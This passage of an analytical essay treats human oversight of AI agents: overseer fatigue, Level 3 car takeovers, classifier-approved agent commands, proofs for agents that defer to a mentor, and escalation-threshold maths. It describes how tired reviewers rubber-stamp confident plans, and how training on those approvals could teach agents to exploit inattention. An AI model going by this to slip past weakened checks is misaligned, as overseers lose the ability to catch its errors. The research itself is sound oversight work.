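Changing an overseer's work may be better than stopping it. In a 1996 flight simulation by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitoring an automated engine display missed many of its failures. Some then did the task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards noticed more failures than people whose task stayed automated throughout. An overseer could similarly do part of the agent's work now and then. Passing the work to a colleague is riskier because the colleague has to learn what the agent has been doing, which creates another handback.

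### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues (August 2026) argue that agents need many such measures at once. In their view, overseeing agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires, and training may then make the problem worse. A tired overseer approves confidently worded plans that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, the next version of the agent learns to write more such plans, and people examine them even less.

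This feedback loop is plausible where developers train on users' approvals, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it. It is also less certain that oversight weakens people's skills than that it weakens their attention. The Norwegian doctors, for example, were not significantly worse after they stopped using AI.

They sort their proposed measures into six groups:

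| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own decision before seeing the agent's; answer a question about what an approval assumes |
| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do unasked; review related changes as a batch; let software check what needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors; watch for reviews that get faster while approvals stay the same |
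| Training and exercises | Do the task regularly without AI; learn to notice your own lapses |
| Workload and scheduling | Take enforced breaks; rotate between tasks; split long jobs into shifts |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving |

Mitchell and colleagues ran no trials, but others have tested some of the ideas on agents. Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompts reduced unsafe approvals. Yan's standing rules didn't make people more careful, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface left users more confident in wrong answers. None of the three studies tried breaks, rotation, changes to reviewers' incentives or regular work without AI.

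Airports have inserted images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to keep screeners alert. Planting bad requests among an agent's real ones might work similarly, because people seem to catch more bad requests when they expect them. A planted command must do nothing if someone approves it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers also used a planted error, but to measure attention rather than improve it.

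Planted errors are much less useful for judging one person. A reviewer who catches half of all dangerous requests could easily catch anywhere from two to eight out of ten. If an employer retrained everyone who caught fewer than four, about one in six of these equally careful reviewers would be sent for retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance.

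They answer three objections, including that people will adapt, which they doubt, and that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that tools help, but reply that people rarely study every detail, that explanations can mislead, and that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. They seem right about fatigue, but better tools can help a great deal when the prompt leaves out something the reviewer needs.

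The last objection is that well-aligned models won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on people's preferences won't produce them if tired people prefer confident, agreeable answers. This is a good reply to anyone who would remove all checks now, but it is less effective against replacing human approval with other software, which doesn't require the agent itself to be trustworthy. Their list includes automated checks, but only as a supplement to human review.

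### What happened to Level 3 cars

Carmakers can avoid takeovers by building cars that reach safety on their own, or by requiring the driver to watch all the time. In 2026, the best-known sellers of Level 3 cars mostly chose constant supervision.

BMW dropped its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, the system cost €6,000 and let drivers look away on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and BMW blamed limited benefit to customers and low demand for the decision. S&P Global (2026) adds that the system regularly deactivated, and that BMW's head of research and development said demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable.

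Mercedes-Benz shelved a system that worked at up to 95 km/h (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). In California and Nevada, it had been limited to 40 mph. According to WardsAuto, the company cited the difficulty of getting approval state by state and doubts about the system's value to customers. The replacement can handle city streets, but the driver must supervise it. A hands-free motorway system due in spring 2027 will work at up to 85 mph, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

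A carmaker also faces higher testing costs, more legal risk and the expense of extra hardware when its car takes over part of the driver's responsibility, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a trade report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz would mainly have to add backup steering, braking and power to turn its new system into a Level 3 one.

Other companies are still pursuing Level 3. General Motors plans to introduce a system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. More models will follow, according to *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs* (Compton, 2026), but the company gave no date for them (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

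China has approved two models for designated roads, one at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h, according to China Daily. Volkswagen has a permit to test in Hefei and is aiming for 2027, but it can't yet sell such cars there, as Lambert (2026) stresses in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4* reports that a mandatory Chinese safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027.

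Neither BMW nor Mercedes-Benz cited poor takeovers by drivers as a reason for retreating from Level 3. Their retreat is therefore evidence that Level 3 was expensive and not very useful, but only weak evidence that it was unsafe. The supervised systems that replaced it rely on the driver even more, because the driver must constantly watch a car that seldom needs help.

Robotaxis come closer to removing the human fallback. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that they are advancing while Level 3 retreats, and Mercedes-Benz itself is testing one in Abu Dhabi. Waymo's cars still request information from remote staff, but nobody has to take the wheel.

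### Letting software decide

The case for removing the human fallback is strongest when people can't do what the design requires of them. Neogi and colleagues say that designers may be unable to rely on a pilot to handle a fault if the pilot would lack the time, awareness or skill. De Winter points out that nuclear power plants exclude their operators from control in some critical situations, and that automatic emergency braking acts without the driver's permission.

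Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to agents. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro had begun building a similar system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. The engineer's colleagues hated approving prompts, but the company thought skipping the checks entirely was too dangerous.

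The people Vorwerck interviewed still make some decisions themselves. The Nuro engineer reviews by hand whatever Claude writes on his behalf about other people's code. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they don't show what most users do. But the exceptions are sensible, because a classifier can more easily judge whether an email leaks a password than whether it will offend a colleague.

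The main argument for keeping a person is that people can deal with problems nobody planned for. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and no checklist or procedure covered the fault in over 45% of those malfunctions, or roughly a quarter of all the incidents. Some rescues therefore depended on improvisation. The analysis includes only successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often pilots make things worse.

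Unlike an aircraft in flight, a blocked agent can usually wait. A company could therefore have software stop dangerous actions immediately and then have a rested person with the right knowledge work out what to do next. That person would still have to understand the problem but would have more time to do so.

That is harder for someone who no longer sees the work. Approving commands is a poor way to follow an agent, but it shows the overseer some of what the agent is doing. Without approvals, the first thing they see after three hours of work may be a summary that leaves most of it out. They also get less practice at recognising normal work, and a harmless-looking mistake, such as the wrong kind of day in an invoice, may go unnoticed.

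Reviewing a random sample of finished work could restore some of this. Suppose one in a hundred of an agent's actions contains a mistake that no automated check looks for, and that the reviewer recognises every mistake they see. A sample of 50 actions would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance:

chance of seeing a mistake = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Three hundred is a lot to read carefully, and with random sampling, most of that effort goes to trivial actions. The programmer would do better letting software approve the commands and spending the time saved on the code that calculates due dates, where a mistake would affect every customer.

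## What does overseer error do to safety guarantees that rely on asking for help?

Even if software approves the routine commands, a person still has to answer the remaining questions correctly. Several researchers have proved that an agent can stay safe by deferring to a trusted human, called the mentor, when it is unsure. The proofs either measure the agent's safety against the mentor's or exclude harm that the mentor causes. They therefore don't cover the mistakes that takeover research would lead us to expect, such as those made after a long absence, a poor summary or too many earlier requests.

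### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities with experience. If it is 95% pessimistic, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. It lets a mentor choose the action if the mentor seems likely to earn clearly more reward than that worst case, or if every plan's worst case is zero.

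Suppose nobody has ever deleted the live invoicing database. One model of the world matches reality exactly until someone deletes the database, after which all rewards are zero forever. Nothing in the agent's experience contradicts this model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering it, assigns deletion a worst-case value of zero, and either does something else or defers to the overseer.

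Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent will probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented event. Designers can make that probability as close to 1 as they like. They don't have to describe the event in advance, but a computer must be able to recognise it within set limits on time and memory. The agent also learns to do at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. However, running it with anything but a very simple set of models would take far too much computation.

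*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and allows several mentors. The agent assigns some probability to a loss much worse than any that really happens, and it hands over to a mentor when its expected reward falls below a fixed level. It also hands over at random to learn from the mentors.

### An agent that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each step a chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances. The agent never sees them and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do.

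Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The second result assumes that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, the agent can act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. As the period gets longer, its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

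This guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps. An agent that did equally well would still satisfy the theorem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if there isn't one, it may be better not to use the agent.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where their actions have lasting effects. They acknowledge that when situations are complicated, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, their limit on questions over the first million steps is about 32,000 if one number describes a situation and about 530,000 if it takes ten.

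### Can the mentor's mistakes depend on what happened before?

| Work | What the mentor's answer can depend on | If the mentor makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Everything that has happened so far | The guarantee excludes any harm it causes |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Everything that has happened so far | The guarantee excludes any harm it causes |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The current situation | The agent may be as unsafe as the mentor |
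| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The current situation, which asking can't change | The agent may do as badly as the mentor |

Cohen and Hutter's proof still holds if the mentor gets worse after a long absence, but only because it guarantees nothing about what the mentor does. If a tired mentor deletes a live database even once, deletion is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing it. Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, but this offers little protection if an exhausted mentor might approve almost anything.

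Ebtekar and Cohen's agent tolerates such mistakes better. If the loss it guards against is large enough, it won't cause a simple kind of event until that kind of event has already happened many times. But their upper limit on how often the agent defers for safety rises in proportion to that loss, so this protection may mean more requests for help. They also acknowledge that more research is needed on how feasible it is for mentors never to cause harm when they inherit the results of someone else's actions. The theatre manager faced this problem with the half-finished refunds.

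In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation. The 2024 model seems to let a designer include the mentor's tiredness in the description of the situation, but the agent would have to detect the tiredness, and a longer description would require more questions. In the 2025 model, the next situation depends on the current one and the action taken, so the number of earlier requests can't affect the mentor.

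The agent also reuses the mentor's answers in similar situations. If a programmer wrongly tells it that "30 days" means calendar days, it may apply that answer to other customers' contracts without asking again.

Some work allows for a less capable mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor sometimes makes the best choice and never makes an unsafe one. This result covers a mentor who lacks skill, but not one who approves a dangerous command.

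Research on learning to defer does not assume that the person is safe. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that these systems learn how often the AI and the human expert succeed, then compare the two rates to decide when to defer. This is more realistic, but a success rate measured when experts are rested may overstate how often they succeed at the end of a shift. *Oversight Has a Capacity* cites methods that account for fatigue and limited capacity.

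Takeover research gives good reason to think that how a situation arises matters. In Hossain and colleagues' study, for example, reviewers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had fuller information. The requests were of the same kind, so a single human error rate would have been misleading.

Asking less often could also create a problem. Under the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, with a common discount factor of 0.99 (which sets how much the agent values later rewards), the chance that a random handover begins falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step one million. Over the same period, the length of each handover grows from about 115 steps to 230. A human mentor would therefore take over less often but for longer, much like the job Bainbridge thought people would do badly.

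### Adding the person's mistakes to the threshold

The usual escalation threshold, 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error, assumes that the person is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju make this assumption by treating the human's preference as the correct answer.

Now let h be the probability that the person gets it wrong after an escalation. Asking then has two costs, the person's time and the chance of another error:

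average cost of asking = cost of asking + h × cost of an error

Acting alone costs the same as before. Dividing both sides of the comparison by the cost of an error therefore lowers the threshold by exactly h, and an agent whose chance of being right is p should ask when:

p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error) − h

Suppose a question takes five minutes, an error takes 20 minutes to repair, and the person is wrong 30% of the time. The confidence above which the agent should act without asking falls from 75% to 45% when the person's errors are counted. An agent with a 60% chance of being right loses eight minutes on average by acting. It loses 11 by asking, five for the question and an average of six for repairing the person's mistakes. The agent should therefore act, even though it would ask under the usual 75% threshold.

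| Cost of an error relative to asking | Person never wrong | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 65% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% | 69% |

When the harm from an error far outweighs the burden of asking, the agent should ask whenever the person is less likely than the agent to be wrong.

Shaikh arrives at the same formula for an agent that has finished its work and is deciding whether to pass the task to a stronger model. His version subtracts the cost ratio from the helper's success rate, 1 − h. He assumes this rate doesn't depend on what has happened so far. That may be a fair simplification for another model, but it is much less suitable for a person who has already answered 60 questions.

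### When more questions cause more errors

Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent makes 100 decisions a day. Its chance of being wrong is spread evenly from almost zero on the easiest to 50% on the hardest, so it makes 25 errors a day if it never asks. When it does ask, it starts with the hardest decisions. The overseer's error rate is 5% plus 0.35 percentage points for each request they get that day:

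h = 0.05 + 0.0035 × number of requests

| Requests per day | Person's error rate | Person's errors | Agent's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 12% | 2.4 | 16 | 18.4 |
| 40 | 19% | 7.6 | 9 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 26% | 15.6 | 4 | 19.6 |
| 80 | 33% | 26.4 | 1 | 27.4 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Total errors are lowest at about 38 requests. At 75 requests the total is back to 25, the same as if the agent never asked. An agent that asks about everything causes more errors than one that never asks.

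Considering each request separately doesn't solve this. If asking is free and the agent asks whenever the person is less likely to be wrong, it makes about 53 requests and the total is 18 errors. Each request looks worthwhile, but it also makes the person slightly worse at answering all the others. The threshold therefore needs one more term:

p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error) − h − (number of requests × rise in h per request)

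At 38 requests, the extra term is about 13 percentage points. To apply this rule, an agent would need to know how busy its overseer is, including with requests from other agents.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* finds a similar pattern in a model that uses scored data on agents' actions. Safety was highest when the agent did not escalate every action. But these are modelling results, and reviewer fatigue is an assumption in that model too.

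Evidence that real people behave this way is limited. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which fits a rising h. Yan's participants didn't check more carefully when they saw fewer prompts, which suggests h may rise only slightly over a few minutes. The best number of requests depends heavily on how quickly h rises, and nobody seems to have measured that for real escalations.

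Errors may also rise suddenly if the person stops checking requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, since they might otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the workload grows with the number of agents and that reviewers can start responding by reflex long before a specific failure gets through. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that h is low. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything will usually handle several hundred requests without an incident.

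### Why the 13.6% catch rate doesn't give h

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and missed the other 86.4%. That miss rate can't be used as h in the formula because the experiment measured something else. If it were used, and asking were a quarter as bad as an error, the threshold would fall below zero and the agent would wrongly never ask.

First, the error rate h covers every answer a person gives after an escalation, including answers to safe requests. Suppose a reviewer misses 86.4% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 3% of safe ones. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, the reviewer's overall error rate is about 4%. If half are dangerous, it is about 45%. Anthropic didn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate the testers' overall rate.

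The testers also weren't responding to an agent that had asked for help because it was unsure, and nothing marked the dangerous prompt as different from the routine ones. A message such as "I can't tell whether the contract means working days" shows the person what to think about, and a reflexive "yes" wouldn't properly answer it.

To estimate h, researchers would need to record real escalations, establish the right answers independently, and compare results across short and long absences, good and poor summaries, and few and many earlier requests.

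### Shared mistakes, extra time and irreversible harm

The adjusted threshold fits cases in which the person's answer replaces the agent's. In these cases, only the difference between their error rates matters, as long as both rates are for the same kind of decision. It doesn't matter whether the two tend to make the same mistakes, because if both would be wrong, the error happens whether or not the agent asks.

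However, a person's average error rate may understate how often they are wrong on the decisions an agent escalates, because these tend to be hard for people too. Suppose the person is wrong 30% of the time overall, but 50% of the time on the hardest contracts. If the agent used the average, it would ask whenever its own chance of being right was below 45%, so it would ask about one of the hardest contracts if that chance was 40%. With the correct error rate, the threshold is 25%, so asking would waste time.

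Shared mistakes matter much more when a person and an automated check both review the same action. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that such a system fails only when both miss the same hazard, and gives the example of a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70%. If their misses are independent, 6% of hazards get past both. But if the assistant misses everything the person misses, 20% get past, the same as with the person alone. A misleading summary could easily cause such shared misses if both rely on it.

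The formula also treats h as fixed, although a person can often reduce it by taking more time. Suppose a five-minute answer is wrong 30% of the time and a 15-minute answer 10%. If an error takes 20 minutes to repair, the quick answer takes an average of 11 minutes, including repairs, and the slow one 17. If an error takes 200 minutes to repair, the averages are 65 minutes for the quick answer and 35 for the slow one. Unlike a driver in a takeover, someone whose agent has paused can usually take the extra time if no other requests are waiting.

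Irreversible harm can justify asking even a poor reviewer when the reviewer can only block the agent's action. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being a mistake that would cost 5,000 minutes, and the reviewer would catch only one in five such mistakes. Asking saves ten minutes on average:

0.01 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 10

That is worth a five-minute question, as long as the reviewer seldom blocks good actions. Asking about every small edit would not be worth it, because errors there do little harm and the extra requests could make the reviewer less likely to notice a serious error.

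A person may also be able to prevent harm without knowing the right answer. Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors need to know only one safe action, such as shutting the agent down, and don't have to recognise every dangerous one. People may well be more reliable at this than at diagnosing a fault just after taking over. But shutting the agent down works only if stopping is safe. If the theatre's agent asks for help after sending a payment but before recording it, the manager can't avoid a mistake just by switching it off.
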